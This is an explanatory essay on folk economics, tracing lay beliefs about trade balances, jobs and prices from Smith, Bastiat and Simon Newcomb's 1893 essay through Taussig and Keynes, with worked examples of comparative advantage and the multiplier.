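# Folk economics: what lay people believe about trade, jobs and prices, from Newcomb to today

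## What folk economics is, and what makes a belief biased

Folk economics is the set of beliefs that people without training in economics hold about trade, jobs, prices and wealth. Familiar examples are that immigrants take jobs, that a country grows poorer when it imports more than it exports, and that a cap on rents makes housing cheaper. Economists have complained about such beliefs since at least the eighteenth century. Large-scale evidence came much later, mainly from a 1996 survey that asked economists and the American public the same questions. Psychologists and anthropologists have since added explanations and experiments. Most people never take an economics course, but they do vote, and governments spend much of their time on tariffs, wages, taxes and prices, so these beliefs have consequences whether or not they are right.

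The economist Paul Rubin (2003), in *Folk Economics*, called the subject "the intuitive economics of untrained people" and set it beside the folk physics, folk biology and folk psychology that psychologists were already studying. The comparison with physics is useful because beliefs about physics are easier to check. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University gave 47 students diagrams of balls travelling along curved paths, and asked them to draw what each ball would do once nothing forced it to curve. The ball goes straight, but 33% of the students drew it still curving after it left a C-shaped tube, and 51% did so after it left a spiral one, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported in 1980. Two-thirds of these students had taken a physics course. The researchers were more interested in how similar the wrong answers were than in how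 many there were. Some students explained that the tube gave the ball a curving momentum which then wore off, which is close to what medieval Europeans thought about moving bodies. The students seemed to have a theory, because if they had simply known nothing about motion, their guesses would have varied widely.

A person can hold that theory and still catch a ball. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) gave the spiral diagram to 24 students, and 62.5% drew the path wrongly. Another 22 students reached for a metal ball as it rolled out of a real spiral tube, and they did far better. A third group, who sat in front of the tube but only chose among drawn paths, did worst of all, which the researchers had not expected. The comparison is loose, because different people did each task and the scoring rules differed. Smith, Battaglia and Vul,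 in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave every task to the same students, who watched a ball swing from a cord on a screen. In one task they moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord, and in another they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into a fixed bucket. Afterwards they drew the ball's path on paper. Their catches and releases fitted correct physics with some noise added, but their drawings did not.

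Economic life has a similar split. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) describes a businessman who does well on eBay, and whose remedy for the American economy, only mildly caricatured, is a naval blockade of Japan and a Berlin Wall on the Mexican border. Folk economics covers what this man thinks of Japan, while much of how he bids belongs to behavioural economics, which brings psychology into the study of decisions. Typical findings of that field, according to the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023), are that people value a thing more once they own it and give more weight to rewards that come soon than to later ones. Someone who cannot bring himself to save for old age is a case for the behavioural economist. If he also thinks that tariffs make his country richer, he holds a folk-economic belief, but he could easily have either trait without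 the other.

In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), the anthropologist Boyer and the political scientist Petersen use the term only for explicit beliefs, the kind a person can state and defend. These beliefs need not be consistent. Several examples in *How People Think about the Economy* (Boyer, 2021), which reprints the article with a new introduction, conflict with each other. People believe that immigrants take their jobs, but also that immigrants live on welfare. They believe that markets are bad for society, but also that having several butchers in town is good because it keeps prices low. By Boyer and Petersen's rule, as restated in *Sense or non-sense* (Bendixen, 2019), a belief qualifies if it is common enough to matter in politics, whether or not it is true.

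Most research on these beliefs has focused on two general claims. One is that lay people see exchange as zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain is another party's loss. The other is that they take a wealth-allocation view of prices, believing that prices and exchange divide up existing wealth but do not affect how much people produce. Rubin combines the two. In his account, folk economics assumes that people trade the same amount of a good whatever its price, and the rest follows from that premise. If there will be a thousand loaves tomorrow at any price, then the only effect of charging an extra dollar a loaf is to move that dollar from the people who eat bread to the bakers.

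However, a person can hold one of these claims without the other. A shopper may think that he and the grocer both gain from his shopping, and still expect a rent cap to have no effect on the number of flats. His neighbour may think that landlords gain at their tenants' expense, yet know that high rents encourage building. Evidence for zero-sum belief is therefore not automatically evidence for the wealth-allocation view, and it helps to check which of the two a study tested.

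### Gains from trade and comparative advantage

Calling either view a mistake requires knowing what economists believe instead. Suppose Ann would sell her bicycle for anything above $40, and Ben would pay up to $70 for it. They settle on $50. Ann is $10 better off by her own valuation, and Ben is $20 better off by his. The trade created no new bicycle or money, but together they gained $30. Economists call this the gains from trade. Both parties benefit when each values what they receive more than what they give up.

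At a price of $60, the total gain is still $30, but Ann now gets $20 of it and Ben $10. So haggling over the price, as people do when buying a used car, really is zero-sum. People who believe that trade is zero-sum mistake the haggling for the whole exchange.

*Lay economic reasoning* (Bhattacharjee and Dana, 2024) reviews what researchers know about how ordinary consumers understand markets. In extracts that the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams reprints in *The Worst Economists in the World*, the paper treats it as an axiom that when two people trade freely, it is a sign that both are better off. That is a little too strong, because a free trade is only a sign that both expected to be better off. Ben may get home and find a crack in the frame. A trade can also harm people outside it, as when a factory and its customers are happy but the town downstream is not. The axiom is a very good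 presumption for a purchase like a bag of groceries, but few economists would apply it to fraud or pollution, and they have written about such cases at great length.

Ann and Ben had a reason to trade because their tastes differed. It is harder to see why two parties should trade when one is better at making everything, and the answer surprises most people at first. Caplan supposes that an American worker can make either 10 cars or 5 bushels of wheat, and a Mexican worker either 1 car or 2 bushels, so the American is better at both. If one American moves from wheat to cars and three Mexicans move from cars to wheat, they produce 7 more cars and 1 more bushel of wheat in total.

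| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One American | 5 bushels | 10 cars |
| Three Mexicans | 3 cars | 6 bushels |
| Together | 3 cars, 5 bushels | 10 cars, 6 bushels |

Output rises by 7 cars and 1 bushel, though nobody has worked harder or learned anything new. (Caplan's book prints "two cars", but his own figures give seven.)

The reason lies in what each worker gives up. An American gives up two cars to grow a bushel of wheat, while a Mexican gives up half a car, only a quarter as much. To make a car, the American gives up half a bushel and the Mexican two bushels. Someone has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than someone else would. The Mexicans have a comparative advantage in wheat, although they are worse farmers than the Americans, because they are even worse at making cars.

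Both sides get some of the extra output at any price between half a bushel and two bushels per car. At one bushel per car, the American sells 5 of his 10 cars for 5 bushels, which leaves him with 5 cars and as much wheat as he used to grow. The three Mexicans, who used to have 3 cars between them, now have 5 cars and a bushel of wheat.

Anyone who accepts the figures has to accept the result, because it follows by arithmetic. But the example assumes that a car maker can become a farmer overnight at no cost, and it counts the three Mexicans' gains and losses together. If one of them cannot farm, he may lose from trade while the other two gain. The theory shows that trade can raise total output and that there is a price at which each country gains, but it doesn't guarantee that the other two will compensate him.

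### Prices, incentives and the number of jobs

Economists answer the wealth-allocation view by pointing to incentive effects, which are changes in what people make, buy or do because a price or a rule has changed. In the extracts from Stewart-Williams, Bhattacharjee and Dana give the example of the maximum price that the Argentine government set for milk in 1959 so that poor families could afford it. If dairies had kept producing as before, the cap would have moved money from producers to families, as the government intended. But many producers could no longer make a profit and switched to other goods, which left the country short of milk.

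People who favour such a cap are right that it makes each litre cheaper, but they miss how it affects the dairies' decisions. The psychologists David Leiser and Yhonatan Shemesh, whom Bendixen quotes, think this is typical of lay thinking about the economy, which "focuses on direct links" and mostly overlooks indirect ones and feedback.

Caplan argues that when people think a payment does nothing but move wealth from one person to another, they judge it only by whom they sympathise with. If profit is a gift to the rich, limiting it is common sense. So is limiting interest, which seems to take from poor borrowers and give to wealthy lenders. Economists reply that both payments buy something. Profit rewards a firm for cutting its costs or making what people want, and interest rewards a lender for waiting. A government that abolished interest would also end most lending, which would not help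 borrowers.

An incentive effect can exist and still be small. A rent cap can hardly change the number of flats this month, because they are already built, but over twenty years it may change that number a good deal. For things in more or less fixed supply, the wealth-allocation view is close to correct over a short enough time, and people who hold it may be relying on what they can observe themselves.

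The same way of thinking leads people to believe that the number of jobs is fixed, so a machine or a newcomer who takes one leaves one fewer for everyone else. Economists call this fixed-jobs belief the lump-of-labour fallacy. Rubin derives it directly from the rest of folk economics, because labour is one of the goods that people trade, and if the amount of every good is fixed, so is the amount of work. People who hold this belief overlook that newcomers also spend their wages, which creates work for others, and that a machine that saves labour in one place frees it for use elsewhere.

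The standard counterexample to a fixed number of jobs is farming. Growing the nation's food occupied almost 95% of Americans in 1800, 40% in 1900 and about 3% by the end of the twentieth century, according to figures that Caplan quotes from the writers Michael Cox and Richard Alm. If the number of jobs were fixed, most Americans would now be out of work, but they moved into other occupations, such as nursing and programming. These figures are strong evidence against a fixed total over two centuries, but they are much less informative about whether a farmhand who lost his job in a particular year found another as good before his savings ran out. Economists who accept the long-run account can still worry about workers like him. Alan Blinder, one of the main economists Caplan cites against protectionism, would lengthen unemployment insurance and pay for retraining and relocation.

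Caplan's term "make-work bias" means a tendency to underestimate the benefits of saving labour, which is slightly different from believing that the number of jobs is fixed. Someone with this bias might know that the number of jobs can grow and still judge a factory by how many people it employs rather than by what it produces.

### Random and systematic error

If many voters are wrong about trade, jobs and prices, the effect on an election's result depends on how their errors are distributed.

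The better policy can win even when most voters are ignorant, if their errors cancel out. Suppose that, of 100 voters choosing between two candidates, ten are well informed and back the one with the better economic policy. The other 90 know nothing and vote at random. If they split evenly, each candidate gets 45 of their votes, and the candidate with the better policy wins by 55 to 45. Caplan, following earlier writers, calls this the miracle of aggregation, and his example has only one informed voter in a hundred. Errors also cancelled out in a real case, when 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was only one pound out.

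If 60% of the 90 uninformed voters err in the same direction, the worse policy gets 54 votes. The other 36 vote with the ten informed voters, but that makes only 46, so the worse policy wins. Even 51 of the 90 would be enough. In Caplan's electorate, where only one voter in a hundred is informed, the worse policy wins if 51% of the rest favor it.

Systematic error is error that leans the same way across people, and averaging does not remove it. A 60% lean toward the worse policy is as damaging among a million voters as among a hundred. Random error tends to cancel out as the electorate grows. If 10 voters in a hundred know which policy is better and the other 90 choose by coin toss, the worse policy wins a majority about one time in eight. With a million voters in the same proportions, this would practically never happen.

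It therefore matters whether folk-economic beliefs are random, like coin tosses, or follow a pattern, like the curved lines that students drew for the ball. Boyer and Petersen agree with Caplan on little else, but they also see a pattern. If people merely lacked knowledge of economics, their opinions would be random or vague, or they would have none, as most of us have none about quantum mechanics. Instead, a few quite specific beliefs turn up again and again.

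A common belief is biased only if it leans away from the truth, so researchers have to know what is true before they can call it biased. Nearly everyone believes that a dropped cup will fall, and that is not a bias because the cup does fall. In folk physics the truth is easy to check by experiment, for example by rolling a ball through a tube. Some economic questions are nearly as easy. Caplan can say with confidence that Americans overestimate how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, because the true figure can be looked up. Whether the public underrates free trade cannot be looked up, so for questions like that researchers usually compare lay people's answers with economists' answers and treat the economists' as correct.

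A gap between the two groups is evidence of lay error only if the experts are right. Stewart-Williams grants that in principle the public could be right and the economists wrong, but says he would bet on the economists. Boyer and Petersen don't judge whether lay beliefs are correct, because they think a true belief in someone who never studied economics needs explaining as much as a false one. Stewart-Williams's bet must be safer on some questions than on others. Anyone who denies that output rises in the example of the cars and the wheat has made a mistake. But economists can be wrong about whether imports have ruined a particular town, and the people who live there may know something the economists don't.

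## From the balance of trade to Newcomb's essay, 1776 to 1893

Economists contrasted their conclusions with public opinion long before anyone surveyed economists or the public. Their first and most frequent target was mercantilism, the early modern doctrine that a nation grows rich by exporting more than it imports and accumulating money. Ministers and merchants believed it, as did ordinary people, and they had an argument for it.

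### The mercantilist argument and Smith's reply

The argument starts from the premise that a nation is rich when it holds a lot of gold and silver. A nation without mines can get these metals only from foreigners, who pay them when they buy more from the nation than they sell to it. The nation should therefore export more than it imports, measured by value. If England sells £10 million of goods abroad in a year and buys £8 million, the balance of trade is £2 million in its favour, and the £2 million arrives as coin and bullion.

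On these premises, trade is zero-sum. Every export is another country's import, so the trade balances of all countries add up to zero. If England has a surplus of £2 million, the rest of the world together has a deficit of £2 million. If money is wealth, England has gained exactly what the others lost, and countries cannot all grow rich by trading.

According to Jacob Viner's *Studies in the Theory of International Trade*, English mercantilists wanted the government to encourage exports and restrain imports, especially of manufactures and luxuries. Many also wanted it to ban the export of coin and bullion. Exporting bullion and foreign coin became legal in 1663. Some writers still wanted the ban restored late in that century, but almost no prominent writer of the eighteenth century did.

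In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith disputed the premise that wealth is money. In a passage that Caplan quotes, he wrote that people suppose a rich country, like a rich man, to be "a country abounding in money". But a man wants money for what it will buy. He is not poorer by the price of a coat when he buys one, and England is not poorer by the price of the wine it buys from France with gold. Smith also argued that a kingdom, like a sensible family, should buy what would cost it more to make. If wealth is goods, one country's gain need not be another's loss, because trade can increase the total, as it did with the cars and the wheat.

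David Hume had already found another fault in the doctrine in 1752, arguing that a country cannot keep accumulating money through trade forever. If England runs a surplus, gold flows in, and prices rise because there is more money for about the same quantity of goods. English cloth then becomes more expensive for foreigners and foreign goods seem cheaper to the English, so the surplus shrinks until the gold stops coming.

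### Other explanations of the belief

Edwin Seligman, an economist at Columbia, defended the mercantilists in *Science Economic Discussion* (1886), a collection by Adams, Ely and colleagues. He wrote that the great writers of the mercantilist period "never entertained such an absurd idea as that wealth consisted of money". He granted that they overrated money as a sign of prosperity, and that some of them put too much weight on the balance of trade. But he thought they aimed to make the nation powerful through industry and commerce, and that the best English writers of the seventeenth century, such as Petty, North and Locke, held views on trade close to those of nineteenth-century economists.

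If Seligman was right, some mercantilists may have had a better reason to treat trade as a contest. A king who wants a larger navy than his neighbour's is in a zero-sum competition, whatever wealth consists of. He may reasonably turn down a trade that would enrich both kingdoms if his neighbour would gain more. John Maynard Keynes later defended part of the doctrine on different grounds, related to employment.

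Caplan has a different objection to Smith, which concerns the public more than the writers. He argues that if people equated money with wealth, they would fear every outflow of it. Yet nobody worries about California's trade balance with Nevada, or about their own with a record shop that sells them music and buys nothing from them. People worry only when the sellers are foreign, so Caplan concludes that the belief stems mainly from distrust of foreigners and that the confusion about money is secondary.

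He adds that people seem to distrust some foreigners much more than others. In the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American attitudes, 28% of respondents between 1983 and 1987 said they disliked Japan, compared with 8% for England and 3% for Canada. In the 1980s, Americans were alarmed by Japanese investment in their country, although British investment was at least 50% larger throughout the decade. Americans also worried more about trade with Mexico than with Canada, although the US trade deficit with Canada was larger every year from 1985 to 2004.

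These comparisons suggest that people react to who the foreigners are as well as to the sums involved. But America's largest trade deficit in the 1980s was with Japan, so the alarm about Japan partly reflected the size of the deficit. The objection is also weaker against the mercantilists themselves, because the king could still tax coin that left Kent for London, but not coin that left for France. A minister who thought of money as the wealth of the state could consistently worry only about the coin going to France. Caplan's explanation and Smith's are also compatible, because someone who distrusts foreigners may find it easy to believe that paying them is a loss. Psychologists have since tested directly whether people confuse money with wealth.

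### Bastiat on work

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat (1801–1850) thought that people judged an economy by how much work it contained, a belief that has nothing to do with foreigners. He attacked this view and named it Sisyphism, after the man in Greek myth who must push a boulder up a hill for ever and who, as Caplan says, is fully employed. A Sisyphist sees progress as more effort for each unit of result, while Bastiat saw it as more result for each unit of effort. His ideal was an unlimited result from no effort, which he said only God attains.

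He argued by taking the popular view literally. If work is what makes a country prosperous, he wrote, we should hope for poor soil and for wheat with little nourishment, since both would give farmers more to do. We should also hope that people become less intelligent, because intelligent people keep finding ways to save labour.

The satire works because hardly anyone would accept those conclusions, but for the same reason it is uncertain how many people held the belief in the form Bastiat ridiculed. A weaver who smashes a loom may know that cheap cloth is good and doubt only that he will find another trade. Bastiat's argument is a good answer to someone who thinks that work is wealth, but it does little to address the weaver's doubt.

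### Newcomb's essay

Simon Newcomb (1835–1909), an astronomer, brought these complaints together and made the public's beliefs a subject in their own right. He came from Nova Scotia and had little ordinary schooling before he took a degree at Harvard in 1858. He became a professor of mathematics in the United States Navy and at Johns Hopkins University. He also lectured on economics at Harvard in 1879–80 and wrote a textbook, *Principles of Political Economy* (1885).

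Newcomb's essay *The Problem of Economic Education* appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in July 1893. It described a disagreement between the established conclusions of economics and the ideas of the public, "not between different classes of economic students or different schools of thought", as he wrote in an extract reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist. He held that the public's ideas were centuries old and that economists had made no lasting impression on them, except perhaps in Great Britain. He thought American laws and public opinion were just what they would have been if Smith, Ricardo and Mill had never lived.

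Newcomb began with the words people used for trade. Newspapers and politicians still called a balance "favorable" when exports exceeded imports and "unfavorable" when they did not, as people had before Smith was born. If those words were taken seriously, two nations could not both gain from trading with each other, because they cannot both send more than they receive. Economists had taught for a century and a half that people trade only when they value what they get more than what they give, and that the same is true of nations. In another passage, which Caplan quotes, Newcomb complained that Americans were suspicious of a foreign nation because it wanted to trade with them.

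He then wrote that a politician who wanted to be correct would have to say that exports will roughly equal imports in the long run, whatever the government does, and that if they could be kept unequal, the nation that imported more would be better off. Newcomb feared for the career of anyone who said so in public. His reason for the second claim is that imports are the goods a nation gets and exports are the goods it gives up. But a nation can import more than it exports for many years by borrowing, and it then owes the difference. Newcomb also reasons too quickly from men to nations. If Americans buy foreign cloth, the American weavers who lose their customers have not agreed to the bargain between the buyers and the foreign weavers.

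Newcomb said that economists and the public disagreed on nearly every question about work. An economist values an industry by how useful and cheap its product is, while the public values it by the number of people it employs and the wages it pays. If two mines each raise a thousand tons of coal a week, one with 100 men and the other with 200, the public considers the second worth twice as much to the country. An economist considers it the worse mine, because it employs another hundred men who could be making something else. Almost a century later, Alan Blinder, whom Caplan quotes, made the same point about job creation. A country can create jobs by producing more, or by making each worker less productive so that the same output takes more workers, and the number of jobs alone doesn't show which has happened.

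The economist's measure assumes that the other hundred men can find work. That was a poor assumption in July 1893, when the United States was in a financial panic and heading into a depression.

Newcomb's best-known case is the debate in Congress in the 1880s over a tax on artificial butter, or margarine. One side argued that manufacturers should be stopped from making it freely because butter might soon cost only ten cents a pound. (In Newcomb's 1886 account in *Science*, the price was seven cents.) Newcomb was struck that nobody in the debate seems to have replied that butter at ten cents a pound would be a good thing. He said economists agreed that progress consists largely in making things cheaper, and that any harm from it is temporary and outweighed many times over. Mangu-Ward's *The butter battle* reports other predictions from the Congressional Record, that "our soils will become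 barren" and that margarine would destroy the dairy industry. Congress passed the Margarine Act.

His last cases concern lenders and landlords. Many states had usury laws, which capped interest rates. Newcomb objected to the general belief that a law can settle the rate, though he did not oppose all regulation of interest and allowed that there might be exceptional cases. If the market rate is 8% and the law allows only 6%, a lender can refuse riskier borrowers or put his money elsewhere, and the people who most need a loan go without. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in a passage that Caplan quotes, observed that the sympathy for poor borrowers behind such laws goes back to the ancient world.

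People also believed that the poor benefit from laws that make it hard to collect rents and debts. According to Newcomb, such laws benefit those who do not intend to pay, at the expense of other poor people. Suppose a landlord needs $90 a month from ten identical flats to stay in business. If all ten tenants pay, he can charge each of them $9. If the law prevents him from removing one who never pays, he has to charge the other nine $10. How much of the loss he can pass on depends on how many other flats there are and how quickly landlords can leave the business, so over a short period he may have to bear most of it himself.

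Newcomb's cases involve three different mistakes. The belief about favourable balances is zero-sum. The beliefs about usury, rents and debts come from the wealth-allocation view, since they assume that the law can improve the terms of a loan or lease for one side without changing how many loans and leases there are. The beliefs about employment and butter count costs, such as labour, as benefits, and benefits, such as low prices, as harms. Newcomb attributed all these beliefs to the same public, but he did not show that the people who held one of them also held the others.

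### Why the beliefs lasted

Newcomb gave several reasons why economists had made so little progress. He thought some beliefs, like the one about employment, were "deeply rooted in human nature". People also disliked what economists told them. The writer Thomas Carlyle had called economics the dismal science, but Newcomb thought it was dismal only in the way that any conclusion about what people cannot do is dismal. He noted that no one blames a meteorologist for reporting that the Atlantic is rough in winter. Yet even intelligent and influential men objected when an economist said that a nation cannot eat its cake and have it too, which every schoolboy learns about himself.

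In his 1886 article in Adams and colleagues' collection, Newcomb described a habit he had often seen in educated men. When told that something was a fact, they would reject it because it might be different or ought to be. This failing differs slightly from disliking bad news, because the men took a statement about what a law would do as a statement about what the speaker wanted.

Newcomb also wrote that the "plain unlettered man" is "more prone to rely on deduction from unproved ..." than the economist is, in a passage that This Is Common Sense reprints under the title *Simon Newcomb*. He was denying that ordinary people reason from plain experience while economists spin theories. Everyone has to use deduction to judge what a cause will do, he argued, and people differ mainly in how carefully they draw their premises from what they have observed. This is an early version of the idea that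 lay people have a theory, like the students who drew the curving ball. The Harvard economist J. Laurence Laughlin thought instead that they lacked knowledge. In *Political Economy and the Civil War* (1885) he wrote that economics had been an unknown science to Americans before 1860, because schools never taught it seriously. On Laughlin's view a teacher has only to supply the missing knowledge, while on Newcomb's the teacher also has to dislodge the theory people already hold. Newcomb warned economists to expect many years of hard work.

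Instead, Newcomb saw "a growing disposition among economists to abandon this particular field of conflict" and to suggest that the common sense of the masses might be a better guide than the theories of students. He wanted economists to keep arguing in public about particular laws. In 1886 he had challenged younger economists to give their frank opinion of the case against cheap butter. He had also asked them about the shipping laws, which allowed only ships built in American yards to sail under the American flag, while those yards paid heavy duties on imported machinery and materials. Congress wanted a merchant fleet and proposed subsidies to get one, while the American company that owned the Red Star line sailed its ships under the Belgian flag. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Newcomb's Lecture Yesterday* shows Newcomb at Harvard in 1906, still explaining popular misapprehensions about economics.

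### What Newcomb knew about public opinion

Newcomb had no data on what people believed, since there were no opinion polls in 1893. His evidence was the vocabulary of trade, existing laws and what congressmen said. He had followed economic debates in Congress for some thirty years, and he wrote in 1886 that on economic theory Congress represents "the time-honored fallacies of the people rather than of their wisdom".

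Laws are an unreliable guide to beliefs, however, because a law can pass when few people believe in it, if those few care enough. A dairyman who wanted a tax on margarine was not mistaken, since cheap butter would have cost him money. The fact that nobody spoke up for cheap butter is better evidence, because it suggests that congressmen did not expect voters to thank them for it. But farming still employed a large share of Americans, so many voters had milk or butter to sell, and their representatives could have kept quiet for that reason even if nobody was confused about the economics.

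A better reason to doubt Newcomb's picture of the public is that an economist at his own university saw the opposite. Richard Ely taught at Johns Hopkins and was a leader of the "new school", which wanted economists to rely more on history and statistics and gave the state a larger role. Replying to Newcomb in *Science* in 1886, Ely wrote that "the ordinary view" in America was that "the state has no right to participate in economic and industrial life". When Philadelphia discussed whether to sell its public gasworks, many newspapers argued for selling because supplying gas was not a city's business, without asking whether the city did it well. Ely thought the public had thoroughly absorbed laissez-faire, while Newcomb thought it had learned nothing from Smith. They may both have been right about different people, because Ely was thinking of magazines and newspapers and Newcomb of Congress,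 but neither could have settled the question without surveying a sample of Americans.

They did agree that economists and the public were at odds. Ely wrote in the introduction to the same collection that unless economics was a humbug, economists were bound to differ from people who held the current doctrines, though he had other doctrines in mind. He said some people had urged colleges to set up professorships, hoping economists would condemn strikes and trade unions, but economists had studied both and found them a necessary part of industrial life.

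### Economists who disagreed

Newcomb's claim that the quarrel was not between schools of economists was harder to maintain, because he had spent much of the previous decade in a quarrel of that kind. In *The Past and the Present of Political Economy* (1883), Ely accused the English economists of deducing everything from a few assumptions, chiefly that people are selfish. He complained that Ricardo had written twenty-five pages on value without a single example from actual life. According to the theory, competition makes wages equal, but in 1873 the wages of English farm labourers averaged 12 shillings a week in the southern counties and 18 in the northern ones, and the gap had apparently lasted for years. Newcomb attacked the longer version of this essay in the *Princeton Review* in 1884.

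The next year Ely and others founded the American Economic Association. Ely recalled in *Political Economy in America* (1887) that one founder described it as an effort to stop any "crust" forming on economics. Barber notes in *Should the American Economic Association Have Toasted Simon Newcomb* (1987) that Newcomb never joined.

Newcomb's position was less rigid than his opponents suggested. In 1886 he compared English economics to a road that had once reached the city. The city had since moved five miles further on, so the road was no longer enough, but it would be foolish to blow up the bridges. He listed the parts that needed rebuilding, among them the theories of wages, profits and the demand for labour. This fits poorly with his 1893 essay, which relies on "well-established economic conclusions" in a dispute that is largely about labour. He could have answered that the purpose of a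 coal mine is to produce coal, and that no theory of wages is needed to see this. Ely, by contrast, said he had searched long and diligently for a large body of fixed economic truths and had found only some truisms.

Some economists openly opposed free trade. In January 1876 an editor of *The Times* of London called free trade an "unquestionable scientific truth", which only the ignorant or the imbecile could doubt. According to Real Economics (2016), the editor singled out Henry Carey, the leading American economist of the time and a firm protectionist, who had written the economic parts of Abraham Lincoln's 1860 presidential platform. Carey died fourteen years before Newcomb's essay appeared, but another protectionist, Simon Patten, was then teaching economics at the University of Pennsylvania. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists two articles by Patten in the same volume of the *Quarterly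 Journal of Economics* as Newcomb's essay, along with Frank Taussig's survey of recent writing on protection.

Patten made a case for tariffs in *The Educational Value of Political Economy* (1890). Free-traders, he wrote, show that trade makes the best use of a country's physical conditions, but they take its people as given. A tariff may change the people, and if it makes them more intelligent and efficient, they may produce more even though they make less use of what nature offers. He compared the two sides to people looking at different faces of the same solid.

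In the example of the cars and the wheat, trade gave the three Mexicans a total of five cars and a bushel of wheat instead of three cars. If a tariff keeps them making cars, and each learns with practice to make three instead of one, they will have nine cars, which is better than what they got from trade. If they never learn, the tariff leaves them with three. The theory of comparative advantage cannot predict which will happen, because it assumes that what each worker can make is fixed. Patten offered no evidence on the question.

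None of this supports the balance-of-trade doctrine. Patten did not argue that imports drain a country's wealth or that one nation's gain must be another's loss, and he thought mercantilism had suited its own time but was now outdated. Ely agreed with the historian John Seeley that free trade between nations was practical only for a country like England, which was fairly safe from war and depended on foreign countries for its wealth. A voter and an economist could therefore both want a tariff in 1893, the voter because he thought imports made the country poorer and the economist because he thought a protected industry would improve its workers. Newcomb had good reason to call the voter's belief a mistake, but someone who knew only that a voter wanted a tariff could not tell which reason he had.

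## Keynes, village studies and fairness polls, 1893 to 1991

In December 1904 the Harvard economist Frank Taussig gave his presidential address to the American Economic Association on free trade, and he was hardly more hopeful than Newcomb had been eleven years earlier. He said the mercantilist view had "a singularly tenacious hold", in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019) reprints from the 1905 text. Even the most intelligent financial journalists, he said, were pleased when exports rose and sorry when imports did. He had no survey of public opinion to go on, so he said only that "probably the immense majority" of people without training in economics felt the same.

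He also described how the mistake happens, in the revised text that appears in Taussig's *Free Trade, the Tariff and Reciprocity* (1920). People who write about trade for the public begin by admitting that a country trades to get imports it can use, but then forget the imports and talk only of gaining by sales and losing by purchases. Adam Smith had said the same of English writers on commerce. If they were right, the same person can give the economist's answer to a general question about trade and the mercantilist's answer to a question about last month's imports.

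Americans had also heard for decades that their wages were high because of tariffs. Taussig replied that American workers earned more because they produced more, and he believed that nearly all economists agreed. But he granted that some industries could not pay such wages without a tariff to keep out competing goods. Workers in those industries were right if they thought the tariff kept up their own wages, even if they were wrong about wages in the country as a whole.

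Taussig thought that, on most of the popular arguments for protection, either "all the economists are hopelessly in the wrong" or the protectionists were reasoning badly, and he was sure it was the protectionists. Thirty years later, Keynes decided that the economists had been wrong on one important point.

### Keynes on idle workers

In 1923 John Maynard Keynes still agreed with Taussig, and wrote that the claim to cure unemployment with tariffs was "the Protectionist fallacy in its grossest and crudest form". He quoted the line in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) as an example of what he had been taught and no longer believed.

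Newcomb objected to the overstaffed coal mine because the extra men could be making something else. But Keynes was writing after years of mass unemployment, when many men without such jobs would have made nothing. He thought mass unemployment could last a long time, because people tend to want to save more than firms want to invest, and interest rates do not reliably fall far enough to close the gap.

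Suppose again that England exports £10 million of goods and imports £8 million, but that many of its workers are idle. Foreigners spend £2 million more on English goods than the English spend on foreign ones, and the firms that make the English goods hire people. The £2 million difference is paid in gold. Where the money supply depends on the stock of gold, more gold lowers interest rates, so other firms can borrow cheaply and build. Keynes pointed out that early modern governments had no direct control over interest rates, so it made sense for them to care about the balance of trade.

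Hume had argued that the gold would raise English prices until the surplus disappeared. Keynes accepted that this can happen, but argued that output rises first while workers are idle, because firms can hire more of them without paying much higher wages. Once wages rise, English goods become expensive abroad and the policy defeats itself. Keynes thought this was how Spain lost its foreign trade in the sixteenth century. The policy also fails if interest rates fall so low that the English lend heavily abroad, because the gold then leaves again.

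Keynes thought that one country's gain from a trade surplus was likely to be an equal loss to another, and that if all countries competed for surpluses they could all end up worse off. He still saw "strong presumptions of a general character against trade restrictions". In Europe after the First World War, such restrictions had often reduced the surpluses they were meant to increase. He preferred that each country lower its own interest rate and invest at home, since this would also give its neighbours more customers.

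Keynes went further in defending useless work. He imagined the Treasury filling old bottles with banknotes, burying them in disused coal mines under the town's rubbish, and letting private firms bid for the right to dig them up. The work was about as pointless as any job Bastiat had invented, yet Keynes claimed that it would end unemployment and probably leave the community a good deal richer.

The extra wealth comes from what the diggers do with their wages. Suppose they earn £100 and, like everyone else, spend three-quarters of any extra income. They spend £75 on such things as bread and shoes. The bakers and shoemakers who receive it spend three-quarters of that, which is £56.25, and so on. If people spend a fraction c of each extra pound, the total rise in income for each pound of new spending is

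1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1 / (1 − c)

Keynes called this number the multiplier. When c is three-quarters, the multiplier is 4, and the £100 raises incomes by £400. The first £100 pays for holes, but the other £300 pays for things people want, made by workers who would otherwise be idle.

In practice the multiplier is smaller, because some of the money goes on imports, and government borrowing may raise interest rates or alarm investors. Keynes estimated from rough American figures that it was about 2.5. The multiplier also shrinks as workers find jobs and begin to save more. In one of his examples, where full employment is 10 million workers, putting another 100,000 on public works raises total employment by 1.2 million if only 5.2 million have jobs, but by only 200,000 if 9 million do. At full employment, extra spending just raises prices. The diggers would then be leaving other work, so Newcomb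 and Bastiat would be right about them.

Keynes said that even in a slump it would be more sensible to build houses than to pay people for useless work, so his argument only partly supports people who value an industry by how many it employs. In the slump of 1893, the wages of the extra men in Newcomb's mine may well have kept some shopkeepers in business, but the men could have earned the same wages building something useful. Keynes's argument also doesn't support the belief that the number of jobs is fixed, since he argued that spending changes it.

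Keynes also defended the usury laws, because he thought interest rates tend to stay too high for full employment, and he noted that Adam Smith had favoured a moderate cap. His argument was not based on sympathy with poor borrowers, and it does not answer Newcomb's objection about riskier borrowers.

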